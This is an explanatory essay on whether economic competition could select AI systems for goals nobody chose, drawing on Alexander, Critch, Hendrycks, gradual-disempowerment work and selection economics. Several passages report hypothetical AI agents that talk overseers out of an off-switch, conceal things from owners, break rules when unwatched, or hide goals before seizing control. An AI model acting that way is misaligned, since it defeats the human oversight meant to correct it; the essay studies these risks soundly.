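# Whether economic competition between firms and states could drive AI systems toward goals that humans did not choose

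## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that competition between firms and between states could determine what goals AI systems pursue, regardless of what their builders and owners want. Firms that earn more grow while less profitable ones close, and states that fall behind in wealth or arms lose ground to those that keep up. Competitive selection is the growth of firms, states, practices or AI systems that win resources and the decline of those that lose them, and it can happen without anyone choosing the winners. These writers argue that the results stay bearable for people as long as people do the work, because a firm that nobody will work for or buy from fails. They expect firms to depend less on people once machines do the work, so that the AI systems that spread are the ones that win resources, whatever their goals.

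An optimising process reliably pushes the world toward a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not anyone intends them. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want, and an institution is aligned if it produces outcomes that the people it affects would endorse. The claim is that competition is an optimising process that could pull AI systems, institutions or both out of alignment.

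### Where the idea comes from

The idea dates back at least to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, which treats machinery as a new kingdom of life. Butler thought that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He held that machines and people depend on each other, and that machines would need people to make more of them until they could reproduce on their own. He expected humans to end up as the machines' well-kept livestock, and he closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how much irony he intended.

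The modern version of the argument starts with two essays by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes competitions that leave all the competitors worse off, and *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an economy whose workers, managers and investors are all machines. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) includes such an economy among its catastrophes, created by market forces without any agent planning it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch cites all three works as forerunners of his *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells the story of a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from companies outside. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) returns to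 Darwin and argues that selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on the institutions around the machines, where people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps.

### Three readings of "goals that humans did not choose"

These writers mean different things by "a goal that humans did not choose." The phrase has at least three possible meanings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

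**(a) An owner picks a goal that people together would reject.** A company tells its AI system to maximise profit, and the system does as told. Somebody did choose this goal, so the phrase fits only if "humans" means people at large. *Ascended Economy?* puts the gap like this: corporations have the simple goal of making money, while people want something more complicated and harder to measure from them, namely that they make money without unethical conduct and without externalities. (An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price.)

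**(b) An AI system acquires a goal nobody gave it, and the goal spreads because it helps the system compete.** Developers adjust a modern AI system's many parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in a goal directly. More than one goal can produce the same good scores. In Critch's story, each company's objective is loosely to maximise production in its sector, but the true objective is an opaque network of parameters left over from early training on productive business practices. Hendrycks imagines AI agents that persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability. Nobody asked the agents to do this, but those that do it stay in use, and developers copy them.

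**(c) The economy as a whole moves as if it had a bad goal, even though no single system has one.** Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system correctly follows the goal its users set for it. Critch calls the general pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a social process that reaches the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and the person in front may change several times on the way. "Goal" is a figure of speech here, and Critch declines to treat such processes as agents. The literal claim is that removing or repairing one participant does not change the result.

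Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the problem is that an owner chooses profit, making AI systems more obedient does not help and may hurt, because an obedient system pursues profit more effectively. The remedy would have to be law, taxation or a change of ownership. If a system has picked up an unintended goal, better training and inspection might catch it. If every system is doing its own job properly, inspection finds nothing wrong. For that case, Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure and building more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

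Actual cases would probably involve both chosen and unchosen goals. Hendrycks describes a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The owner chooses that change, but a system that learns to avoid getting caught by regulators may also learn to conceal things from its owner, which the owner did not choose.

### The multipolar trap

The standard explanation for why competitors do what none of them wants is the multipolar trap, in which each competitor gives up something all of them value because the others will do so. *Meditations on Moloch* describes fourteen examples, from arms races to cancer, and names the pattern after the god of child sacrifice. The most precise example is about fish farms.

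A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all the farmers run one, each earns $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off. He earns $999 and the others earn $699. When they see his accounts, they switch their filters off too.

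If *k* of the other farmers have switched off their filters, a farmer who keeps filtering earns 700 − *k* dollars and one who stops earns 999 − *k*, so stopping always gains a farmer $299. Once more than 300 farms have stopped, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they all began with, but each remaining farmer still earns more by joining them. The process ends with all thousand farms polluting the lake and earning nothing, which no farmer wanted.

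The essay's solution is an outside authority that requires filters and enforces the rule. Alexander lists three other things that limit how bad traps get: spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can go, and the fact that firms and politicians win partly by satisfying customers and voters. He fears that technology erodes the physical limits and the need to satisfy people, while coordination may not improve fast enough to compensate.

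A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds this too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are wholly selfish. It suggests that niceness can triumph if people are only 95 per cent selfish. In the lake example, a farmer who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total, so anyone who values a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents or more will keep it running. If being 95 per cent selfish means valuing a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents, that is too little here, but it would be enough if the filter cost $40. So a modest amount of goodwill can be enough, but only where the sacrifice is small relative to the harm it prevents.

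Goodwill has a second problem, which the reply's figure leaves out. The considerate farmer earns $699, while Steve earns $999. If farmers use their profits to buy more farms, Steve's share of the lake grows even if nobody changes their mind. A trap can therefore work by replacing considerate people as well as by tempting them, and the argument about AI relies on replacement at least as much as on temptation.

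### The argument in six premises

No one of these works states the whole argument in the form below, but between them they supply all of it.

1. Competition selects: whatever wins resources grows, and whatever loses them shrinks.
2. What competition selects differs from what people want.
3. The gap has stayed small because institutions need people.
4. AI removes that need.
5. Selection then reaches the goals of AI systems faster than people correct them.
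6. No competitor can safely leave the race alone.

Another example from *Meditations on Moloch* shows how the middle premises fit together. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, competing to survive, would sacrifice anything for a small advantage. It cannot let the coffee get too bad, because Americans would stop buying it, and it cannot let wages fall too far, because Ethiopians would stop picking it. Now suppose the owners find a pesticide that raises the yield and makes customers ill without their knowing why. The owners can then sell more coffee while serving their customers worse, which is the gap in the second premise. Then suppose someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person can. The owners lose their reason to treat pickers tolerably. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to whole economies and states. They argue that institutions have served people fairly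 well largely because they ran on human labour and thought, and that the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen institutions without it.

The fifth premise is about speed. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that a single human lifetime could hold millions or billions of generations of AI systems if those systems come to design and modify their successors. Inquiries and new laws take years. Butler believed the reverse about the machines of his day. He thought machines had few useless leftover parts because people remove such parts promptly, while nature works slowly. Which of them is right about AI seems to depend on who decides what gets copied. If a developer tests each version and discards the bad ones, frequent new versions give people more chances to correct the system. This is domestication, in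 which humans control which variants are reproduced, as with dogs or crops. Fast generations work against people only after people stop deciding which versions get copied. Hendrycks expects them to stop, because checking is slow and rivals will skip it.

That expectation depends on the sixth premise, which repeats the fish-farm trap with human oversight in place of the filter. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes strong pressures to replace people with AI and reduce oversight despite the possible harm. In one version of Critch's story the competitors are governments: some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and the stricter ones follow or lose significance. The word "alone" matters in the premise because farmers who cannot afford to filter alone can still agree to filter together. Hendrycks grants that unprecedented global coordination could prevent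 the struggle that selection depends on.

Different versions of the claim depend on different premises. An owner who sets an AI system to maximise profit has chosen its goal, so that version does not need the fifth premise. The version in which a goal nobody chose spreads depends on that premise almost entirely. The version in which the economy drifts while each system does its job depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, about institutions' need for people. A critic could therefore refute Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI without much weakening that of Kulveit and colleagues. Showing that firms and states will go on needing people would weaken more versions of the claim, since a business that still depends on workers and customers has a reason to drop a system that harms them, wherever the system's goal came from.

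### Two other accounts of AI risk

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with the two that get most of the attention, which are takeover and deliberate misuse. In a takeover, a badly trained system has goals its makers did not intend, perhaps hides them for a time, and then acts abruptly to seize control. Deliberate misuse includes cyberattacks and the creation of new bioweapons. The claim about competition does not depend on a system that seeks power, as takeover does, or on a person who wants to cause harm, as misuse does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent causing one defining event. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, says in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that people could lose control in this way even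 if efforts to keep AI systems from seeking power succeed.

This claim overlaps with concerns about AI takeover and misuse. The systems that win in Hendrycks's account deceive people and seek power, and someone living through the last stage might see no difference from a takeover. The difference is in the cause, which is a long process of selection among many systems rather than a fault in one. An owner who pursues profit knowing that outsiders will suffer is also close to misusing AI.

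The takeover account and the competition account are also partly incompatible. If one system pulls so far ahead that it can suppress every rival, competition ends and the outcome depends on the goal that system already has. *Meditations on Moloch* treats this as the best hope available, provided that the winning system shares human values. Two years later, Alexander ended *Ascended Economy?* by doubting that his machine economy would ever exist, because he expected superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it. Hendrycks thinks it is more reasonable to expect many useful systems that spread and improve step by step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but is "very uncertain"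 how likely the various scenarios are.

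## How competition selects without anyone choosing

Economists have argued that a population of firms can come to behave as if it had a goal that none of its managers has, because firms that win resources grow and those that lose them shrink. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) began with a problem in the textbooks of his day, which assumed that firms maximise profit. Managers cannot see the future, so every plan has a range of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit and another a narrower range, the aim of maximising profit does not determine which is better. Alchian therefore looked for an explanation that did not depend on managers' reasoning. Profitable firms stay in business, whether through skill or luck, and firms that make losses disappear.

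He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't know. Anyone who meets the survivors later may credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations were moved to a different road, the pattern of traffic would change even if no driver changed course.

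Another of his examples is closer to the argument about AI. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. By the same reasoning, an economy could replace workers with AI even if no existing firm decided to, as long as firms started with different mixes of people and machines and the mixes with more machines were cheaper.

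Alchian argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, so it only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that businesses prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation, and otherwise lose resources and can survive only with outside support. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection of papers on evolution and business strategy quotes this passage and calls Alchian's version "much milder". Stephen Enke had suggested in 1951 that the stronger version would hold if competition were intense enough, because only firms close to the best possible position would then earn the normal profit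 they need to survive.

The difference between the two versions matters for AI. On Alchian's version, a company that keeps costly human checks on its AI systems can last indefinitely if its rivals are wasteful in some other way, but on Friedman's it cannot.

### Objections from other economists

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) objected that selection achieves little unless successful behaviour persists and spreads. Alchian had proposed imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. But an imitator has to guess why a rival is doing well. Winter argued that if the rival found its profitable behaviour by accident, other firms cannot learn it. He also thought that selection would be weak where competition was weak.

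Winter later helped to build a model in which selection does work. In Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms reinvest their earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. According to Blume and Easley's survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), this result depends on fixed prices and on every firm having access to the same technology. Nelson and Winter themselves recognised that as one way of doing business spreads, it changes prices, which may make a different way the most profitable. Blume and Easley had found in 2002 that if prices respond, only profit maximisers remain in any steady state, but the economy may never reach one, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way.

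In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found another reason to doubt that competition keeps institutions loyal to their principals. (A principal is the person or body that a firm, manager or AI system is meant to act for.) In their model, owners want the largest possible stream of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. A firm that serves them perfectly keeps only up to a certain amount in reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that hoards its earnings serves its owners worse but lasts longer. So even among companies that don't use AI, the behaviour most likely to survive differs from the behaviour owners would choose.

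### The Price equation

The general form of the argument comes from George Price, a population geneticist. His equation splits the change in any average characteristic into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a number measuring the characteristic in each member of a population, and z̄ is its average. Each member's growth factor is w, so a member with w = 1.1 grows by 10 per cent in a round, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and the characteristic, which is positive if members with more of the characteristic tend to grow faster. The last term covers changes within members. In that term, Δz is how much a member's own characteristic changes during the round, and E takes the average, with faster growers counting for more.

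Suppose two AI agents each do half the work in a market. When nobody is watching, agent A never breaks a certain rule and agent B breaks it with probability 0.2, so the average probability is 0.1. In each round, A's business stays the same size and B's grows by 10 per cent, perhaps because breaking the rule saves time. After one round, B's share of the work has risen from 50 to 52.4 per cent (0.55 / 1.05), and the average probability of rule-breaking has risen to about 0.105 (0.524 × 0.2).

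The equation gives the same answer. The average of w times z is 0.110, and the product of the two averages is 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.105, so the covariance is 0.005. Dividing by 1.05 gives a rise of about 0.0048. Neither agent has changed its behaviour, so the last term is zero. If nothing else happens, the average reaches 0.144 after ten rounds and 0.198 after fifty. It cannot exceed 0.2, because growth only shifts business between the two agents and does not produce a worse one.

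Suppose B's developer retrains it during the first round, and its probability of breaking the rule falls by about 0.009, to 0.191. The last term is then about −0.0048, which cancels the rise. If the retrained B keeps its growth advantage, the next round needs a further cut of about 0.008, and B's probability has to be down to 0.1 by the time it has nearly the whole market. If rule-breaking is the reason for B's growth, each correction also slows B down, which makes it easier to keep the average steady. But B may simply be the quicker agent, for reasons unrelated to its rule-breaking. The average rises just as much in that case, because the covariance does not depend on what causes the growth.

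A trait also spreads only if its carriers grow faster than their competitors. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, points out that a gene whose carrier saves the entire species does not become more common, because everyone benefits equally. The filters in Alexander's fish-farm example do even worse, because each one helps all the farms equally but only its owner pays for it.

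The equation is true of any population, but the growth factors have to be established separately. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point against Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked for a formal model instead of a verbal argument, and said the model should include the fact that people, at least early on, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. In the example, customers who notice the broken rule might leave. If that gives B a growth factor of 0.9, the average falls to about 0.095 in one round, which is the result people wanted, and the first premise still holds.

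### Who ends up with the wealth

A body of theorems describes what happens when investors compete for long enough. The theorems concern a market in which traders can buy a security that pays one unit if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. Economists call a market complete when traders can use such securities to insure against or bet on every possible event.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that a trader who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else, and divides the savings among securities in proportion to the true probabilities, eventually owns everything, provided nobody else has an equally good rule. Gamblers know a version of this investment rule as the Kelly rule. *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* summarises examples from the same work in which even the best-informed trader's share of wealth shrinks to nothing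 because that trader uses some other rule.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) studied traders who do the best they can given their own beliefs and preferences. He showed that if some of them forecast correctly and all are equally patient, only those who forecast correctly survive. Blume and Easley extended this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) to every allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, which includes the outcome of any complete market. They found that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives.

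For the simplest case, in which events are independent draws with fixed probabilities, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ p log(p / q)

β is the trader's discount factor, meaning the weight the trader puts on the next period relative to the present one, so a patient trader has a β close to 1. For each possible event, p is the true probability and q is the probability the trader believes. The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero for a trader whose beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, in the sense that their consumption falls towards zero.

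Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One believes that the probability of heads is 0.5, and the other believes it is 0.6. They are equally patient, and both have the logarithmic preferences that Blume and Easley use in their example. Each head multiplies the accurate trader's wealth, relative to the other's, by 5/6, and each tail multiplies it by 5/4. A head and a tail together multiply it by 25/24, a gain of about 2 per cent per toss. At that rate, the accurate trader's relative wealth doubles about every 34 tosses. A difference in patience can reverse the result. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98, their indices are about −0.051 and −0.041, and the accurate trader vanishes.

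The traders' other preferences do not appear in the formula. Every period, each trader gives up goods in futures that seem unlikely in exchange for more goods in futures that seem likely, and an impatient trader also gives up later goods for present ones. The effects of these trades compound without limit. A trader's attitude to risk eventually stops mattering because its effects do not compound in the same way.

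In this model, a trader who wants to build hospitals and one who wants to fill warehouses with paperclips do equally well if they save and forecast equally well. For AI, this means that this kind of selection neither pushes systems towards bad final goals nor protects good ones. But a trader's goals can affect how fast they spend. Someone who pays for people's needs today saves less than someone who reinvests everything, and in this model the reinvestor ends up with the wealth.

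Losing traders agree to every trade, because each one looks good by their own beliefs. So we can learn from the theorem who ends up rich, but very little about whether the process was good for anybody. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a measure of welfare for economies in which people disagree about the future, and describes circumstances in which restrictions on trading score better by that measure.

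The theorem also fails in conditions that look a good deal like the real economy:

- When markets are incomplete, over-optimistic investors can push up the price of an asset so far that rational traders choose to consume more now and save less. That choice is right for them, and because of it they vanish. The Blume and Easley results then no longer hold, and other preferences can matter for survival.
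- The proof assumes that the total amount of goods stays below some ceiling. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that the market eliminates bad forecasters if either total resources or the traders' relative aversion to risk has such a limit, but that the result does not extend much further.
- Attitudes to risk matter again in an economy of very many small traders, according to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), because one tiny trader's consumption can grow without limit even if the total cannot.

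The theorem is weak evidence about any actual market because nobody can insure against every contingency and economies grow. It also covers only trade, which leaves out polluting, stealing, lobbying for laws and building successors, the activities that worry people who make the argument about AI.

### How strong selection is

Selection can be real but too weak to matter, and Alchian himself thought that luck could explain much of what looks like selection. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are even again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen would be after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck. Alchian concluded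 that nobody can infer anything from its age without knowing how many companies started out and what risks they took.

Productivity offers a more direct test. If selection were as strong as Friedman supposed, badly run firms should be scarce. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much output as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the average ratio is over five to one. Some of this gap may reflect higher prices rather than efficiency, because most of the data record revenue instead of physical output. But Syverson notes that more efficient producers tend to charge less, and that measures based on physical output show even wider gaps.

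According to the same survey, more productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have examined, and the movement of business towards them accounts for a substantial part of overall productivity growth. Competition therefore does select for productivity, though it leaves many mediocre producers in business.

Individual leads also fade. The studies that Syverson cites imply that a plant keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity lead from one year to the next. If each round lasted a year and B's growth advantage over A shrank by 30 per cent a year, the average rate of rule-breaking would level off at about 0.116, far short of 0.2. This is reassuring only if the lead fades because B falls back towards A's level, since rule-breaking still spreads if A's owners switch to B or copy what B does.

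Management practices seem to be hard to copy. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found that 40 per cent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Such plants share an owner, who has good reason to spread the better practices and faces no trade secrets in doing so. This fits quite well with Winter's doubts about imitation between rivals.

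In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), a reply to *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that perfect competition, where a firm fails if it gives up any advantage for something it values, is rare. He thinks most people and firms have slack, meaning room to act without a binding constraint, and can use some of it for things other than winning. Syverson's figures support him. If some plants in an industry get half as much output as others from the same inputs, small sacrifices in that industry are clearly not always fatal.

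But slack protects a firm's survival better than its market share. In the example, agent A has a growth factor of 1.0, so it never shrinks and is in no danger of failing, though after 25 rounds it has only 8 per cent of the market. Whether that is a loss depends on whether influence comes from surviving or from being large. A small AI developer that hopes to set standards for everyone else has probably lost something that matters to it, while a small bakery that bakes as it likes has not.

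Biologists since Richard Lewontin have treated variation, inheritance and differential success as enough for natural selection, but Yudkowsky argues that the selection they produce may add up to very little over time. DNA copies itself with about one error in a hundred million per base per generation, so a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread, and a further gene that depends on it can then arise. Companies do spin off other companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied. If a company's descendants barely resemble it after four generations, at most four generations of selection can accumulate. In the Price equation, this poor copying appears in the last term and offsets the gain from the covariance term.

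Yudkowsky grants that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but he compares this to stars that explode early and so are missing from the night sky. Later stars do not inherit the survivors' features, so nobody expects stars to contain complicated machinery for burning longer. Human designers supply the complicated features of companies, which would take hundreds of bits of information to specify. Bankruptcy adds only a handful of bits, so by this measure people still do nearly all the choosing.

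A few bits can still matter if the designers have already produced a range of candidates. Five bits are enough to pick one candidate out of 32. One reader made a similar reply under Yudkowsky's post, using the example of self-replicating machines with a circuit that stops them after a while. If one machine's copies lacked a working circuit, its descendants could take over without evolving anything complex, since all the complexity was there from the start.

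### What exact copying changes

AI systems differ from companies on the point that Winter and Yudkowsky stress, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly and run as many copies as its computers allow. A rival that buys access to a successful model gets the same model without having to guess why it succeeds. Every copy has whatever goals the original has acquired, whether or not anyone knows about them.

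The objection from poor heredity is therefore much weaker, but exact copying creates a different obstacle, because there is nothing to select among if all the copies are the same. Yudkowsky raised this point about tiny self-copying machines. He supported a proposal to encrypt their building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the result, which would prevent small errors from being inherited. With no variation in the characteristic, the covariance is zero however fierce the competition, so a thousand firms running the same model could drive each other into bankruptcy without changing that model's goals.

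Variation would have to come from elsewhere, such as the different instructions that customers give the same model, as in Hendrycks's story of the company that rewrites its rule about the law. Firms can copy instructions perfectly and alter them in seconds, so selection among AI agents seems likely to work fastest on what owners tell the systems to do. Goals that a model acquires in training vary only between models and versions, so selection has fewer alternatives to work with. How closely a new model resembles its predecessor also depends on the data, training method and tests its developer chooses, much as a spin-off's resemblance to its parent depends on who founds it. The resemblance could become closer if developers train new models on the output of older ones, or leave more of the development work to those older models.

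Exact copying also makes correction easier. A developer that retrains agent B can replace all the copies it controls at once, whereas an owner who wants to improve management has to persuade one plant after another. Whether the correction happens depends on whether developers notice the rule-breaking and want to remove it even though B is winning customers. Competition also puts pressure on that decision, which is part of domestication.

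## When markets give people what they want and when they do not

The argument's second premise is that competition selects for something other than what people want, but in ordinary markets there is a good case for the opposite. A business makes a profit when customers pay more for its product than it paid workers and suppliers to make it, and any of them could have refused the deal. So the businesses that grow are, roughly, the ones that turn things people value less into things people value more. Economists call this consumer sovereignty, because buyers decide what firms produce by choosing where to spend. Buyers don't have to agree, either. If one shopper in twenty wants goat's milk, a shop can stock some, whereas an election gives winners and losers the same government.

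Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that markets also use information that nobody could collect in one place. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. No planner could direct these changes, because the knowledge is scattered among people who each know about one idle machine or one half-empty ship. People's priorities are scattered in the same way. A market can serve wants that nobody has written down, which is attractive to anyone worried about giving a machine the right goal.

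Hayek's example also shows a drawback of the price system. The users of tin cut back in the same way whether the new bidder makes hospital equipment or landmines, because they can learn from the price only how much somebody will pay, not who is paying or why.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists can prove a version of the case for markets, called the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, the outcome of a competitive market is efficient, meaning that no other feasible arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

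To prove this, suppose another arrangement would be better for Anna and worse for nobody. Anna has already bought the best things she could afford, so her share of the new arrangement must cost more than her income at current prices. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as their income, because otherwise they could already have bought something just as good and had money left for something extra. The new arrangement therefore costs more than everyone's income combined. But firms have already chosen the most profitable production they could at those prices, and all the profits are part of somebody's income. Nothing the economy could produce is worth more than that total, so it could not produce the new arrangement.

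The proof works only if buyers know what they are buying and firms are too small to influence prices. There must also be a market for everything people care about, including goods delivered later, and deals must not help or harm anyone who isn't part of them.

Efficiency is a low standard even when all this holds. If one person owns everything, the outcome is efficient, because any improvement for the others would make the owner worse off. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow reports the argument of Bergson, Lange and Samuelson that this standard cannot guide social policy.

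### Where the proof breaks

The step about Anna's purchases fails when there are externalities, because she may care about something that no shop sells. Suppose a dye works earns $100 on a batch of cloth but dirties a river, which costs a laundry downstream $150. The laundry could pay the dye works $120 to cancel the batch, and both would be better off. One laundry might be able to make that deal, but ten thousand households that each lose a cent and a half probably could not.

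The step about firms fails when a seller has market power. Suppose a course of medicine costs $10 to make, and three patients would pay $100, $60 and $20 for it. A single seller who has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit, $100, by selling to two patients at $60. The third patient goes without, although he would pay twice what the medicine costs to make. If rival sellers pushed the price down to $10, all three would buy it.

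People with poor information can't recognise the best thing they could afford. The standard example is used cars. Suppose half the cars are sound and half are faulty, and only the owners know which. A sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a faulty one is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,000 to its owner. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $6,000. Owners of sound cars refuse, so only faulty cars are left on the market.

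Other problems remain even if every step of the proof is valid. The theorem takes people's wants as given, wherever they came from. A cigarette company that hands out samples to teenagers can get a sixteen-year-old to want cigarettes, then sell them to that person for fifty years. Each sale may be efficient by the economist's standard, because by then the smoker does want the cigarettes. It is hard to say which wants the company should have served instead, since the wants people had before the advertising also came from somewhere.

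### Wants weighted by wealth

Wealth is another problem that the proof does not touch. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market's outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's satisfaction:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Here u₁ is the first person's satisfaction and a₁ is that person's weight, which is larger the less satisfaction they would get from an extra dollar. An extra dollar usually matters less to the rich, so their weights are larger. Equitable Growth concludes in its *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper that the desires of the people who need least count most. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, each person's weight is their wealth, as another Equitable Growth post explains.

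In an economy with 100 loaves of bread and two people, who have $90 and $10 to spend, the price settles at $1 and they get 90 and 10 loaves. This division maximises 90 log *x* + 10 log(100 − *x*), where *x* is the number of loaves that go to the richer person. With equal weights, the best division would be 50 loaves each.

Now give the last $10 to the richer person, who buys all 100 loaves while the other starves. There is no monopoly, no pollution and no misinformation in this economy, and the outcome is efficient, because feeding the second person would take bread from the first. A person with no income has a weight of zero. (Nobody chose these weights, which only describe the outcome, and comparing them assumes that bread satisfies both people equally.)

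Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that standard textbook models exclude starvation by assuming that everybody could survive without trading. They drop this assumption, and real famines suggest that they are right to. *Survival under Uncertainty in an Exchange Economy* quotes a finding, from the literature on Amartya Sen's account of famine, that some of the worst famines came with no significant fall in food per head. Prices can move so far against some people that they can't buy the food that is available.

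People influence what markets produce by spending money, and most people of working age get that money from wages. The argument about AI therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will still need to hire them.

### An app that its users would pay to remove

The case for consumer sovereignty depends on inferring from people's use of a product that they are better off because it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using American college students who use TikTok or Instagram. They ran the experiment online in the summer of 2023, and their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

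The economists first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they had a computer draw the amount on offer. A student who asked for less than that amount could receive the full offer, so exaggerating would only risk missing an offer they would have accepted. TikTok users asked for $55 on average and Instagram users for $47.

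Next, the students said how much money they would accept, assuming the researchers were also offering money to all the other participating students at their university. The averages fell to $39 and $37, as expected if an app is less useful when fewer friends use it.

Then the students considered a four-week shutdown of every participating student's account, including their own. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this and Instagram users $6. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay something.

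Bursztyn and colleagues define the trap with two quantities. When other students use the app, u(1) is a student's satisfaction from using it too, and u(0) is the satisfaction from staying off it. Both are measured against a world without the app, which is set at zero. The payment a student would need to quit while others stay on measures u(1) − u(0). A student is trapped if u(0) < u(1) < 0. For the average TikTok user, u(1) is −$24 and the difference is $55, so u(0) must be −$79. This student would be better off if TikTok didn't exist, but much worse off as the only one without it. This is a multipolar trap among customers instead of firms. It is also an externality, because no student can buy a campus without TikTok.

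There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. When the economists asked Instagram users directly, 57 per cent of those who agreed to join and 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app. According to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than would pay for a shutdown.

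The evidence that the trap exists seems stronger than the estimates of its size. The economists put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps, who on average placed a large positive value on having those apps exist, so the questions do not automatically lead people to wish a product away. Among people who used Instagram but wished it did not exist, 76 per cent gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40 per cent for TikTok.

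There may be similar traps in other markets. In a 2023 draft of the paper, the economists reported that 44 per cent of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would prefer a world without any of them, and that 91 per cent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so the answers are weaker evidence.

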